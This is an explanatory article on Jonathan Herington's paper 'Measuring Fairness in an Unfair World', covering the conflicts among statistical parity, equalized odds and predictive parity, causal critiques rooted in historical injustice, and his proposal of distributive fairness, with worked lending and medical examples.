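# Jonathan Herington's "Measuring Fairness in an Unfair World"

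## Three families of fairness measures and why they conflict

*Measuring Fairness in an Unfair World* is a paper on algorithmic fairness, the study of whether software that classifies people treats social groups fairly. Its author, Jonathan Herington, is a philosopher at the University of Rochester who works on research ethics, public health ethics and the ethics of AI. The paper appeared in February 2020 in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), on pages 286 to 292. Herington argues that the three most popular families of statistical fairness measures rest on assumptions that do not hold in an unjust world. He proposes looking instead at how using an algorithm changes the distribution of benefits and burdens between groups, an approach he calls distributive fairness.

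Computer scientists designed the measures for situations in which an institution uses an algorithm to estimate, from data, something about a person that it cannot yet observe. This fact, such as whether a borrower will default, is the target property, T. The label or score the algorithm gives the person is the classification, C. The sensitive attribute, A, is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that defines the groups being compared for fairness. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the target property, so a group in which 500 of 1,000 borrowers would default has a base rate of 50%.

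### The three families

Unconditional independence requires the classification to be statistically independent of the sensitive attribute. For a yes/no classifier and two groups, a and b, that means:

C ⊥ A, or P(C = 1 | A = a) = P(C = 1 | A = b)

The sign ⊥ stands for "is independent of", and P(X | Y) is the probability of X among the people for whom Y holds. The formula requires the algorithm to flag the same share of each group, which most writers call statistical parity. The formula does not include T, so an auditor can check for statistical parity without learning who would have defaulted. In *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) link this convenience to the measure's popularity in legal and professional frameworks. One of their examples is the framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which asks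 for an equivalent check when an organisation uses profiling to pick people for closer investigation.

Target-conditional independence makes the comparison only among people who are alike in the target property:

C ⊥ A | T, or P(C = 1 | T = t, A = a) = P(C = 1 | T = t, A = b), for t = 0 and t = 1

Equalized odds, the main example, has two parts. With t = 1, the formula requires equal true positive rates, so the classifier must flag the same share of future defaulters in each group. With t = 0, it requires equal false positive rates, so someone who would repay is equally likely to be wrongly flagged whichever group they belong to.

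Classification-conditional independence turns the condition round and compares people who received the same classification:

T ⊥ A | C, or P(T = 1 | C = c, A = a) = P(T = 1 | C = c, A = b), for every value c

This family requires a given label to carry the same information about everyone who gets it. Predictive parity applies this requirement to flagged people. Each group must have the same positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the target property. When the algorithm gives a probability instead of a yes or no, the corresponding measure is calibration within groups. Of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, for example, 30% should turn out to have the property. Calibration is slightly stronger than the formula because it also requires the scores to match the actual rates.

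The same three conditions are often called independence, separation and sufficiency. *The Fairness Field Guide* credits this scheme to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, who observed that most fairness criteria in the literature are properties of the joint distribution of group membership, outcome and label. Such measures can show how often these three occur together, but not how they came to do so.

### A lender with two groups of applicants

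These conditions can conflict, even though each sounds like something a fair lender would want. In an invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. Of these, 500 in group 1 and 200 in group 2 would default. The classifier flags 80% of the future defaulters in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group would default.

In group 1, then, the classifier flags 400 of the 500 defaulters. If those 400 make up 80% of the flags, there are 500 flags in all, and 100 of them are for people who would have repaid. Group 1 contains 500 such people, so the false positive rate is 20%. In group 2, the classifier flags 160 defaulters and 40 of the 800 repayers, so the false positive rate is 5%. A creditworthy applicant from group 1 is four times as likely to be wrongly denied a loan as one from group 2, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

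Suppose the lender closes that gap by flagging more people in group 2, until its false positive rate is also 20%. It now flags 160 people who would repay alongside the 160 who would default, so the share of flagged people who would default falls from 80% to 50%. Statistical parity would require the lender to flag half of group 2, as it does of group 1. If it still caught the same defaulters, it would have to flag 340 people who would have repaid.

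| | Group 1 | Group 2, equal PPV | Group 2, equal error rates | Group 2, equal share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters flagged | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Repayers flagged | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 | 160 of 800 | 340 of 800 |
| Share of group flagged | 50% | 20% | 32% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 20% | 42.5% |
| Flagged people who would default | 80% | 80% | 50% | 32% |

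Improving the predictor for one group does not resolve the conflict either. If the lender found a better predictor for group 1 and cut that group's false positive rate to 5%, it would flag 25 repayers there along with the 400 defaulters. The classifier would be better by most standards, but it would still fail predictive parity because the PPV would be 94% in group 1 and 80% in group 2.

Even the original classifier meets only half of classification-conditional independence. The people it flags would default at the same rate in both groups. But of the 500 people it clears in group 1, 100 would default (20%), compared with 40 of the 800 it clears in group 2 (5%).

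### What the theorems prove

The pattern is general, and the algebra is short. Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them have the target property. Write TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. The classifier correctly flags TPR × pN people. Since those people are a fraction PPV of everyone it flags, the number of wrongly flagged people must be (1 − PPV)/PPV times as large. Dividing that number by the (1 − p)N people who lack the property gives the false positive rate:

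FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

For group 1 this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and for group 2 it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05, as before. The equation comes from Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), a study of tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so the false positive rates must differ too. A classifier that satisfies predictive parity therefore cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates when the base rates differ.

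Equal base rates remove the problem. So does a PPV of 1, because a classifier that never flags anyone wrongly has a false positive rate of zero in every group. Such a classifier avoids the conflict in Chouldechova's equation even if it misses some defaulters. But the full classification-conditional measure also requires that unflagged people default at the same rate in both groups. Missed defaulters prevent this when base rates differ, so only perfect prediction removes the conflict.

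Chouldechova's argument grew out of a real dispute over COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that American courts have used to estimate the chance of reoffending. According to Bargh and colleagues, the tool's design was fair by the standard of predictive parity, but a later analysis found it unfair by the standard of equalized odds. Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to be wrongly labeled high-risk, and white defendants were more likely to be wrongly labeled low-risk. Both findings can be correct when base rates differ between the groups.

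The conflict also arises for risk scores, such as those COMPAS issues, so it does not depend on crudely cutting a score into "high" and "low". Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan showed this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), using three conditions on a risk score. The first is calibration within groups. The second, balance for the positive class, requires that people who have the target property receive the same average score in each group. The third, balance for the negative class, requires the same for people who lack it. The two balance conditions extend equal error rates from labels to scores. No score can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

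The reason is again a matter of counting. In a calibrated group, the scores must add up to the number of people who have the property. Let y be the average score of those people and x the average score of everyone else. Then py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to:

x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

If a group has a default rate of 50% and its defaulters have an average risk score of 0.7, its repayers have an average score of 0.3. If the default rate is 20% and the defaulters' average is the same, the repayers' average is 0.075. Two groups with different default rates can share both averages only if every defaulter scores 1 and every repayer scores 0.

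Both results set the second family against the third. Statistical parity has its own quarrel with equalized odds, and Bargh and colleagues worked it out in January 2026. The share of a group that a classifier flags is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. Equalized odds fixes TPR and FPR at the same values for both groups. If the shares are to be equal as well, subtracting one group's expression from the other's leaves:

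(p₀ − p₁) × (TPR − FPR) = 0

Either the base rates are equal or the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. In the second case, the classifier flags people who have the property at the same rate as people who lack it, so it does no better than chance. An earlier paper had already reported the base-rate condition, but this derivation is simpler and can be drawn as lines on a graph.

In their mortgage example, a bank preselects applicants whom it expects to repay, so a positive label here is good for the applicant. Of 6,000 experienced workers, a third would repay, and of 2,000 young workers, a tenth would. The bank can satisfy both equalized odds and equal selection rates by selecting 30% of repayers and 30% of non-repayers in each group, but the selection then gives no information about who will repay. A classifier that selects 70% of repayers and 30% of non-repayers in each group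 is much more useful and still satisfies equalized odds, but it selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones.

The remaining pair, statistical parity and classification-conditional independence, can conflict even when prediction is perfect. If the algorithm gives each label to the same share of both groups, and people with the same label default at the same rate in both, then the two groups must have the same overall default rate. When their overall rates differ, the algorithm can't satisfy both measures.

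### Where Herington begins

People often respond to these theorems by arguing about which measure to keep. Herington accepts in the first sentence of his abstract that computer scientists have shown the conflict, then turns to a prior question about the "implicit idealizations" that the measures make about the causal structure of the settings where people use them. If those idealizations are false, a classifier could pass or fail a measure without our learning much about whether anyone has suffered an injustice.

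The theorems leave this question open because they hold regardless of why the base rates differ. In the equations, p could be a rate of disease or a rate of arrest, and the same numbers would produce the same conflict.

In *Measuring Fairness in an Unfair World*, Herington uses a medical case to introduce the causes of base rates. Suppose skin lesions are malignant more often in women than in men. A perfectly accurate algorithm will classify women as higher risk than men, and so fail unconditional independence, only because malignancy is unequally distributed. Bias in the algorithm and real differences in the target property both affect this measure, and it cannot distinguish between them.

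Suppose that 10 in every 100 lesions are malignant among women and 5 in every 100 among men (the figures are invented). The perfect algorithm flags exactly those lesions. For every 100 lesions in each group, a hospital could achieve statistical parity only by ignoring five cancers among the women, sending five healthy men for unnecessary treatment, or doing some mixture of the two. No patient has a complaint that these changes would resolve. The perfect algorithm also satisfies the other two families of measures, because it catches every malignant lesion in both sexes, raises no false alarms in either, and labels every lesion correctly.

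Herington presents this problem as the motive for the two conditional families, which try to control for differences in base rates. It seems to me a decisive objection to statistical parity in a clinic, but only because nobody did anything wrong to cause the difference in base rates.

Herington also had doubts about the conditional measures, which he stated more bluntly in an earlier abstract. In that version, printed in the AIES programme for its second Saturday spotlight session (2020), he covers only the target-conditional and score-conditional families and describes them as "measures of the injustice of the contexts in which they are deployed". The lender's figures suggest one way to understand this. Its classifier had the same TPR and the same PPV in both groups, so the whole gap between false positive rates of 20% and 5% came from the factor p/(1 − p), which reflects the applicants'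 circumstances rather than the software. In the published abstract, he drops that wording and extends the criticism to all three families, but he does not say which of them a lender or a hospital should prefer. Controlling for base rates seems sensible in the skin-lesion case. His argument against the conditional measures starts with whether it is still sensible when injustice helped to produce those rates.

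## How past injustice and unmodelled oppression undermine the measures

To control for a base rate, an auditor compares only people who are alike in the target property. How much the auditor learns depends on what caused that property. In *Measuring Fairness in an Unfair World*, Herington argues that historical injustice and "ongoing unmodeled oppression" make the measures' causal idealizations false. His abstract states this only in general terms, but causal graphs, a standard tool in epidemiology, can help reconstruct the reasoning.

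### What conditioning does in a causal graph

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means the first influences the second. Suppose exclusion from well-paid work leaves people with small savings, which make default more likely. The graph is then a chain, exclusion → savings → default, with savings as the mediator. Exclusion and default will correlate even though no arrow joins them.

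Two variables can also correlate because they share a cause, known as a confounder. *Proceed with Caution* (Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, 2021) mentions that redlining, a discriminatory practice that cut Black and other marginalised communities in the United States off from loans, left their neighbourhoods with more heat-radiating pavement and fewer trees. If redlining also made residents more likely to default, a lender's software could find more defaults in hot neighbourhoods, even though the heat doesn't cause them.

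Conditioning on a variable means comparing only cases in which it has the same value. According to course slides from UCSF, conditioning on a mediator or a confounder blocks the association that runs through it, while conditioning on a common effect of two variables creates an association between them. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016) call this created association collider bias in *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*. For example, a bank might refuse anyone with either small savings or a record of missed payments. Even if the two are unrelated among applicants, they are related among the people the bank refuses, because anyone refused despite large savings must have missed a payment.

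### What each family takes for granted

Each family of measures works as a test of an algorithm if a particular graph is correct. (The graphs are reconstructions.) Unconditional independence suits cases where group membership is unrelated to the target property. If the classification then varies with the group, the algorithm is probably the cause. The skin-lesion case violates this assumption because the rate of malignancy differs between the sexes.

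Target-conditional independence suits cases where group membership (A) affects the classification (C) only through the target property (T), as in the chain A → T → C. Conditioning on T then blocks the path, and C no longer depends on A. Any remaining dependence must come from another route, such as software that uses race directly.

Classification-conditional independence holds under a different chain, A → I → T, where I is the input features and the classification captures everything in them that helps predict the target. People with the same classification then have the same chance of defaulting, whichever group they belong to.

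An auditor who applies a measure to the wrong graph can misread the result. For example, the lender's classifier with equal error rates depended on group membership only through default, yet the people it flagged in group 1 were more likely to default than those it flagged in group 2. Conditioning on the classification does not block the arrow from A to T, so the classifier fails the measure even though it adds no group difference.

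Herington had worked on this problem a year earlier with the philosopher Bruce Glymour. In *Measuring the Biases that Matter* (2019), they used causal graphs to study four kinds of bias, distinguished by the dependence each measure detects.

| Kind of bias | What depends on group membership | Corresponding family |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural bias | The algorithm's score | Unconditional independence |
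| Outcome bias | The final result, such as a denied loan | The same test, applied to the decision |
| Behavior-relative error bias | The score, among people who behave alike | Target-conditional independence |
| Score-relative error bias | Behavior, among people with the same score | Classification-conditional independence |

People usually defend the two error measures as a guard against disparate impact (a rule's uneven effect on different groups, whatever its intent). Glymour and Herington concluded that they are actually "complicated and unreliable measures of procedural biases", meaning disparate treatment (treating people differently because of their group). They added that the right measure of procedural bias depends on one's account of why disparate treatment is wrong.

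To measure error itself, they recommended a measure of accuracy such as the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. If the lender gave everyone in group 1 a risk of 0.5 and everyone in group 2 a risk of 0.2, both sets of scores would be calibrated, but the Brier scores would be 0.25 and 0.16, so the predictions for group 1 would be worse. The Brier score is a sensible way to compare the quality of predictions, but it can't detect an injustice that makes people easier to predict, and a perfect predictor scores zero in every group.

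### A perfect predictor after past exclusion

Return to the two groups of 1,000 applicants, and suppose that group 1's default rate would have been 20%, the same as group 2's, if employers and banks had not shut its members out for decades. The exclusion raised the rate to 50%. The graph is now attribute → past exclusion → target → classification, and the argument from historical injustice can be reconstructed in five steps:

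1. Past exclusion raised the default rate in group 1.
2. The target-conditional measure compares people who are alike in whether they would default, so it leaves out any influence of group membership that runs through default.
3. A classifier can therefore satisfy the measure while turning the whole effect of the exclusion into refusals.
4. It is unfair to burden people further on account of a disadvantage that injustice imposed on them.
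5. So a classifier can satisfy the measure even though the lender's use of it is unfair.

A perfect predictor makes the point most sharply. It flags the 500 people in group 1 who would default and the 200 in group 2. Like the perfect algorithm for skin lesions, it satisfies both conditional families. Yet without the exclusion it would have flagged 200 people in group 1, so the other 300 refusals trace to injustice. (That figure compares totals, and does not reveal which 300 of the 500 would have repaid in a fairer history.)

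Better prediction can even remove the only sign that something is wrong. The lender's original classifier also refused 500 people in group 1 and 200 in group 2, but its unequal false positive rates violated equalized odds. Replacing it with the perfect predictor would help the repayers whom the lender had wrongly refused. It would also satisfy equalized odds, even though group 1 would still have 300 more refusals than it would have had without the exclusion.

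Statistical parity does show a difference, because the predictor flags 50% of one group and 20% of the other. But it would show the same difference in a second town with the same default rates, where group 1's higher rate comes entirely from risky business ventures that its members freely chose. The perfect predictor would flag 500 and 200 people there too. Any measure calculated only from group membership, default and classification must have the same value in both towns, so no such measure can identify which town has the injustice.

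The moral premise in the fourth step is the easiest to dispute. Philosophers discuss it as compounding injustice. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in an abstract for the Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness (2020), describes this as citing facts that result from past injustice to justify what in effect further disadvantages its victims. In his example, a society unjustly pressures women into taking longer parental leave than men, and employers then cite that longer leave as a reason to prefer male applicants. Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar whose work he builds on, defends the worry in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*. She thinks data-driven decisions differ from older ones only in degree, but may compound more injustice because they use more data and institutions can make more kinds of decisions this way.

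A lender could reply that it had no part in the exclusion, and that a loan someone cannot repay may leave them worse off than a refusal. The second point is strong, so the 300 extra refusals do not show that the lender should have approved those loans. But they do show that a lender can get a perfect result on both conditional measures while injustice leaves group 1 at a large disadvantage. A lender who offers that result as proof of fairness leaves out the past exclusion, which is the part of the history that matters most to group 1.

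### Oppression that the model leaves out

Herington's argument about unmodelled oppression also threatens a more modest defence of the measures. A defender might accept all the points above but reply that equalized odds was only meant to show whether the algorithm adds unfairness of its own, and that the perfect predictor adds none.

Here the injustice is ongoing, and it affects more than the target property. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach cite Herington for the claim that structural injustice is a confounder, since it influences both an applicant's features and their credit risk. Group membership (A) exposes people to oppression (S), so one path runs through the input features (I), A → S → I → C, and another runs to the target (T), A → S → T. Conditioning on the target does not block the first path.

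Suppose a lender's software flags everyone with a gap in their employment history, and members of group 1 have more gaps because they have worse access to childcare and employers lay them off first. Of the 500 people in group 1 who would repay, 200 have a gap, compared with 80 of the 800 in group 2 (the figures are invented). The false positive rates are 40% and 10%. The software applies one rule to everyone and has no record of anyone's group, so an auditor will find no hidden use of group membership. The difference in rates still matters, because creditworthy people in group 1 are four times as likely to be refused. The lender also chose to rely on employment gaps, and could look for a better predictor. But the auditor cannot use the difference in false positive rates alone to distinguish a fault in the software from the effects of oppression on people's working lives.

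Conditioning can also create a difference between groups when the lender's algorithm is no more likely to refuse one group than the other. In another invented case, 100 people in each group have heavy gambling debts, and all of them would default. Oppression causes another 400 people in group 1 to default, and ordinary bad luck causes another 100 people in group 2 to default. The algorithm detects only gambling debts, so it flags 100 people in each group.

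The algorithm satisfies statistical parity, and every person it flags would default. But it flags 100 of 500 defaulters in group 1 and 100 of 200 in group 2, so its true positive rates are 20% and 50%. The rates differ because of collider bias. Gambling and group membership are unrelated among applicants, but both lead to default, so they become related among defaulters.

A regulator who insisted on equalized odds would now be making an odd demand, because the lender could comply by refusing loans to 150 more defaulters from group 1, all of whom oppression had driven into default. The lender could also comply by lending to 60 of the gamblers in group 2, which would do nothing for group 1.

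Measuring the oppression (S) and adding it to the model would solve only part of the problem. If group membership (A) influences everything else only through S, conditioning on S blocks every path from A and removes the remaining dependence. The auditor would then no longer blame the software for what oppression did, but the lender would pass however heavily the oppression weighed on group 1, which repeats the historical argument. A richer model lets the auditor ask a more precise question about the software, but somebody still has to decide which causal paths matter morally.

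### Requiring statistical parity when the difference is unjust

*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) argues against an obvious repair, which is to require statistical parity only when injustice explains why the groups' base rates differ. Under this rule, a lender could enforce parity if injustice caused the difference, and a hospital could ignore it if the cause was innocent. The paper builds the most careful version of the rule it can before arguing against it.

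Hertweck and colleagues start from a framework by Friedler and colleagues, which distinguishes the qualities a decision-maker wants to know about (the construct space), the evidence it has about them (the observed space) and its predictions (the decision space). Measurement bias occurs when the evidence makes groups look more different than they are. Hertweck and colleagues draw from this work the rule that a decision-maker should use statistical parity if and only if there is measurement bias and the groups are equal in the construct space.

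That rule would not call for parity in group 1's case, however unjust the history. The perfect predictor has no measurement error, and the groups' real default rates differ. To deal with such cases, Hertweck and colleagues add an earlier stage, the potential space, which represents people's innate potential before their circumstances shape them. They use the term "life's bias" for whatever makes groups diverge as potential develops into realized ability.

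Hertweck and colleagues illustrate the two biases with a lending case from Reuben Binns, in which women's credit histories look worse than men's. Lenders may have been more lenient towards men who paid late, which would be measurement bias. Or women may more often be single parents and so find repayment harder, which would be life's bias. The women aren't responsible for what lowers their scores in either case, and Hertweck and colleagues take this as the moral reason for treating the two biases alike.

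They do not think all life's bias is unjust, though. Some philosophers hold that parents who read bedtime stories to their children do no injustice, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and leads to unequal test scores. Extra medical spending on a population with a high rate of a genetic disease also counts as life's bias in their sense, and it is plausibly just. The refined rule therefore requires parity if and only if the groups have equal innate potential and there is either measurement bias or unjust life's bias. Applying it takes a theory of justice as well as data, because luck egalitarians, who object to inequalities for which people are not responsible, will disagree with followers of John Rawls about which life's bias is unjust.

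The rule looks attractive in their hiring example. Two groups have the same potential to become good salespeople, but one has less money, so its members take odd jobs while members of the other group do unpaid internships. Parity in hiring would correct for a disadvantage the poorer group did not choose. In the loan example, the rule would require the lender to flag equal shares of the two groups.

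Hertweck and colleagues nevertheless reject this rule. They set measurement bias aside for simplicity, examine each half of the "if and only if", and conclude from two counterexamples that the rule does not hold in general. They argue that whether to use parity cannot depend only on whether the differences in predictive features are just.

Counterexamples to each half of the rule are easy to construct. Suppose that two groups are equally susceptible to lung cancer at birth, but housing discrimination has confined one of them to streets beside a polluting highway. As a result, a larger share of that group's suspicious scans show cancer. The difference is unjust, so the rule requires parity. But parity would do the same damage here as it did with the skin lesions, and any missed cancers would be in the group that discrimination has already harmed. So the objection to parity in a clinic holds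 even when the difference in base rates is unjust.

Parity can be the right requirement even where the rule does not call for it. Suppose a city uses an algorithm to choose members of a citizens' assembly by predicting who will attend, and younger residents attend less purely because they prefer to spend their evenings elsewhere. There is no injustice to correct, but the city still has good reason to select equal shares of young and old, because the assembly is supposed to represent both.

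None of this supports the conditional measures. Hertweck and colleagues discuss only unconditional independence, and the perfect predictor still satisfies both conditional families while refusing 300 extra people. Parity may also remain useful as a prompt for investigation. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) distinguishes fairness metrics from fairness constraints. In the loan example, a gap between 50% and 20% is a good reason to ask how group 1 came to default more often, but if parity were a constraint, a lender with a perfect predictor could meet it by refusing 300 people in group 2 who would have repaid.

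The cancer case challenges the moral premise in the argument from historical injustice. Like the lender's classifications, the hospital's carry the effects of past discrimination and disproportionately flag the group that suffered it. But a flagged patient gets treatment that may save their life, while a flagged loan applicant is refused. The statistical relations among group membership, target property and classification can be exactly the same in both cases, so to determine whether the algorithm adds to the injustice, an auditor has to find out what happens to the people it flags.

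## Rectifying injustice and the proposal of distributive fairness

Herington's third argument in *Measuring Fairness in an Unfair World* is that unjust circumstances sometimes make it legitimate for a sensitive attribute to affect classifications. The resulting difference between groups can be part of the remedy for an injustice. But under all three families of measures, some dependence on the sensitive attribute counts as a fault, so an institution could fail them because it was trying to remedy the injustice.

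### Two cases of rectification

Herington's main example is affirmative action, in which a university or employer explicitly considers race to compensate for the past exclusion of Black people from education and professional jobs. In an invented example, suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to a university with 50 places, and 40 applicants in group 1 and 60 in group 2 are well prepared. If the university draws lots among the well-prepared applicants, it will admit about 20 from group 1 and 30 from group 2. If it instead reserves 25 places for each group, it will admit 62.5% of the well-prepared applicants in group 1 and 42% of those in group 2. Reserving places therefore violates target-conditional independence, with preparation as the target property.

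But the reserved places also satisfy statistical parity, because the university now admits 25% of each group. Herington writes that rectification through redistribution "will necessarily require statistical associations between attributes and classifications". "Necessarily" is too strong if he means the overall association, since race affects who gets in here even though the groups' overall admission rates are equal. Affirmative action is therefore a better objection to equalized odds than to statistical parity. Anyone who thinks it wrong to consider race in admissions will also reject the example.

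His other case avoids that dispute because nobody intends the association between race and the algorithm's scores. The algorithm predicts which older people will need health support services. Herington finds the association unsurprising and thinks it may be legitimate if it directs aid to the most vulnerable people. He judges it by which race it favours and how it affects equality overall.

A test of independence measures the gap between groups but not its direction. Suppose an algorithm offers support to 30% of Black residents and 20% of white residents, or the other way round. The rates show which group is ahead, but statistical parity fails by ten percentage points in both cases. If injustice has left Black residents in worse health, the first pattern may reduce an inequality that the second would increase.

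A real algorithm with a similar purpose disadvantaged Black patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial product that health systems use to find patients with complex needs. Because the algorithm predicted health care costs instead of illness, it gave Black patients the same risk scores as considerably healthier white patients. Correcting this would raise the percentage of Black patients among those receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

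This case supports Herington's point about direction, but it doesn't count against every standard measure. With illness as the target property, the original scores violated classification-conditional independence, because people in one group were sicker than people in the other group with the same score. An auditor who chose cost as the target could have missed this.

### What distributive fairness compares

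Herington's alternative, distributive fairness, assesses an algorithm by how its use affects "all things considered equality between races, genders and other sensitive attributes". It still compares groups, but by the benefits and burdens people end up with, not just by how they are classified. In the earlier abstract that AIES printed, he called his proposal "justice-sensitive independence", a name closer to those of the measures he was criticising.

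An effect is a difference between two situations, so a distributive measure needs two distributions. The simplest reconstruction compares the gap between groups before and after an institution deploys the algorithm:

change in gap = |U₁(after) − U₂(after)| − |U₁(before) − U₂(before)|

Here U₁ and U₂ are the average amounts of some good in each group, and a negative result means that the groups have become more equal. But a before-and-after comparison can be misleading if something else changes at the same time. Suppose a gap of 20 grows to 25 during a recession, but would have grown to 30 without the algorithm. The algorithm has reduced inequality by 5, even though the formula gives an increase of 5. To measure the algorithm's own effect, we therefore need to compare the actual gap with the gap that would have existed without it.

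Later work has developed this idea under the name prospective fairness. *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) argues that it often makes no sense to call a predictor fair or unfair without considering the policy it serves. Its main example is software that predicts long-term unemployment. An employment office could use the same predictions to give training to the people at highest risk, or to withhold it from them as hopeless cases. The predictions would have the same statistical properties under both policies, but the people at highest risk would fare very differently. *What if algorithmic fairness is a category error?* (Narayanan, 2025) likewise describes the link between an algorithm's statistical properties and real-world outcomes as nebulous at best.

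Zezulka and Genin also cite a technical reason to look past the moment of training. Mishler and Dalmasso showed that a predictor satisfying either conditional family at training will violate it after deployment, because the predictor changes decisions and those decisions change the target property. For example, suppose 30% of both the men and the women with a certain risk score would have stayed unemployed. If the office then gives them job training that helps the women more, the two rates will no longer match.

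### How the currency changes the verdict

Herington lists several candidates for the "currency of justice", the phrase philosophers use for the good whose distribution matters. Some people want to minimise inequality of income, wealth, resources or wellbeing. Others doubt that anyone can eliminate inequalities in wellbeing, and focus on opportunities or luck. A third group focuses on people's status or power as citizens.

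This choice can reverse how we judge a single algorithm. The lender's perfect predictor, for example, refuses everyone who would default, which is 500 of the 1,000 applicants in group 1 and 200 of the 1,000 in group 2. Suppose a loan makes borrowers who repay it $2,000 better off and those who default $3,000 worse off, and the alternative to using the predictor is to lend to everyone.

| | Lend to everyone | Use the perfect predictor |
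|---|---|---|
| Average change in wealth, group 1 | −$500 | +$1,000 |
| Average change in wealth, group 2 | +$1,000 | +$1,600 |
| Share who can borrow, group 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Share who can borrow, group 2 | 100% | 80% |

If group 1 starts out poorer, lending to everyone widens the wealth gap by $1,500, while the predictor widens it by only $600 and leaves both groups richer, so someone who cares about wealth should prefer the predictor. But for someone who cares about the opportunity to borrow, the predictor creates a gap of 30 percentage points where universal lending creates none. If the lender is a co-operative in which only borrowers can vote, the predictor also denies a vote to half of group 1 and a fifth of group 2, and it isn't obvious that any financial gain makes up for that.

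Counting consequences solves the problem of the cancer and loan cases, because a flag that leads to treatment now has a different value from one that leads to refusal. It doesn't automatically solve the problem of the two towns, where the same default rates come from past exclusion in one and freely chosen business ventures in the other, because the wealth figures would be identical. An auditor could distinguish the towns by measuring bad luck, but only if they already knew why people default. Measuring power raises another difficulty, since Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, doubts that the field's current methods can account for structural injustice.

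### Levelling down and priority to the worst-off

Even people who agree on a currency can disagree about how to distribute it. Suppose two groups of equal size have average wellbeing of 40 and 60, and a government must choose among three algorithmic policies. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum of averages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 60 | 100 | 20 |
| Policy 1 | 42 | 75 | 117 | 33 |
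| Policy 2 | 40 | 45 | 85 | 5 |
| Policy 3 | 50 | 62 | 112 | 12 |

Maximising the total favours policy 1, even though it widens the gap. Minimising the gap favours policy 2, and giving priority to the worse-off group can favour policy 3.

It seems odd to call policy 2 progress, since it narrows the gap only by taking 15 points from group 2, and group 1 gains nothing. This is the levelling-down objection to strict equality. An egalitarian can answer that equality is one value among several, and that policy 2 is better in one respect but worse overall. But a measure based only on the gap would still rank policy 2 best.

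Ordinary acceptance decisions can raise the same problem. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) models a decision-maker who weighs fairness when setting each group's acceptance threshold. When the aim is equality, improving fairness can mean accepting fewer people from the advantaged group. Under the model's Rawlsian alternative, named for John Rawls's concern for the worst-off, giving fairness more weight never raises either group's threshold.

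Herington himself would give priority to the people who have least, and accept inequalities if society has "done as well as we could for the least well-off". He calls this principle prioritarian, but the quoted wording is closer to maximin, the rule of making the worst-off position as good as possible. Maximin favours policy 3, because its lowest value is 50, compared with 42 and 40 for the other policies.

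Prioritarianism usually gives the worst-off extra weight without ignoring everyone else. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, write the group version as a weighted sum:

score = k × (average of the worse-off group) + (average of the better-off group), where k > 1

Policy 3 beats policy 1 by 162 to 159 if k is 2, but loses by 137 to 138 if k is 1.5. The two policies tie at k = 1.625, so a government that gives group 1 only slight priority would still choose policy 1, which has the widest gap. Maximin is the extreme case, in which k is infinite. Policy 2 has a lower average than policy 3 in both groups, so it can't win at any weight.

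Herington makes an exception for some goods, such as voting access, for which he thinks "we should demand strict equality". He thinks that identifying the other exceptions needs more work. Voting access is likely an exception because the value of a vote depends on how many other people vote. Suppose a city uses an algorithm to place polling stations, and people vote if and only if they can easily reach one. One plan gives easy access to 60% of group 1 and 80% of group 2, and another gives it to 62% and 95%. Priority to the worse-off group favours the second plan, because 62% is more than 60%. But if the groups are the same size, group 1's share of all votes is 39% under the second plan, down from 43% under the first.

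The levelling-down objection is weaker here, because reducing group 2's access would increase group 1's influence. Opening more polling stations near group 1 would still be a better way to equalise access. The exception is plausible, but it makes distributive fairness harder to apply, since the auditor has to decide which kind of good is being distributed before choosing a rule.

### Group averages and the people behind them

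All these calculations use group averages, whereas most theories of distributive justice are about individuals. In *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024), Hertweck, Heitz and Loi ask how theories about individuals can support criteria about groups. They object to simply replacing "individual" with "group" and "utility" (the benefit or harm to a person) with "expected utility".

Applying maximin to group averages can overlook the people who have least. Suppose everyone in group 1 has 50 under policy 3, but 10% of group 2 have 8 and the rest have 68. The averages are still 50 and 62, so priority between groups still favours policy 3. Now suppose that under policy 1 everyone in group 1 has 42 and everyone in group 2 has 75. The worst-off people have 42 under policy 1 but only 8 under policy 3, so a rule that gave priority to the worst-off individuals would favour policy 1.

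Averages can also mislead when there is a threshold. Hertweck and colleagues imagine one group in which 95% of people are just above the level they need to survive and 5% are far below it, and a second in which 95% are just below that level and 5% are far above it. The first group's average can be below the threshold and the second's above it, although nearly everyone in the second group has too little to survive.

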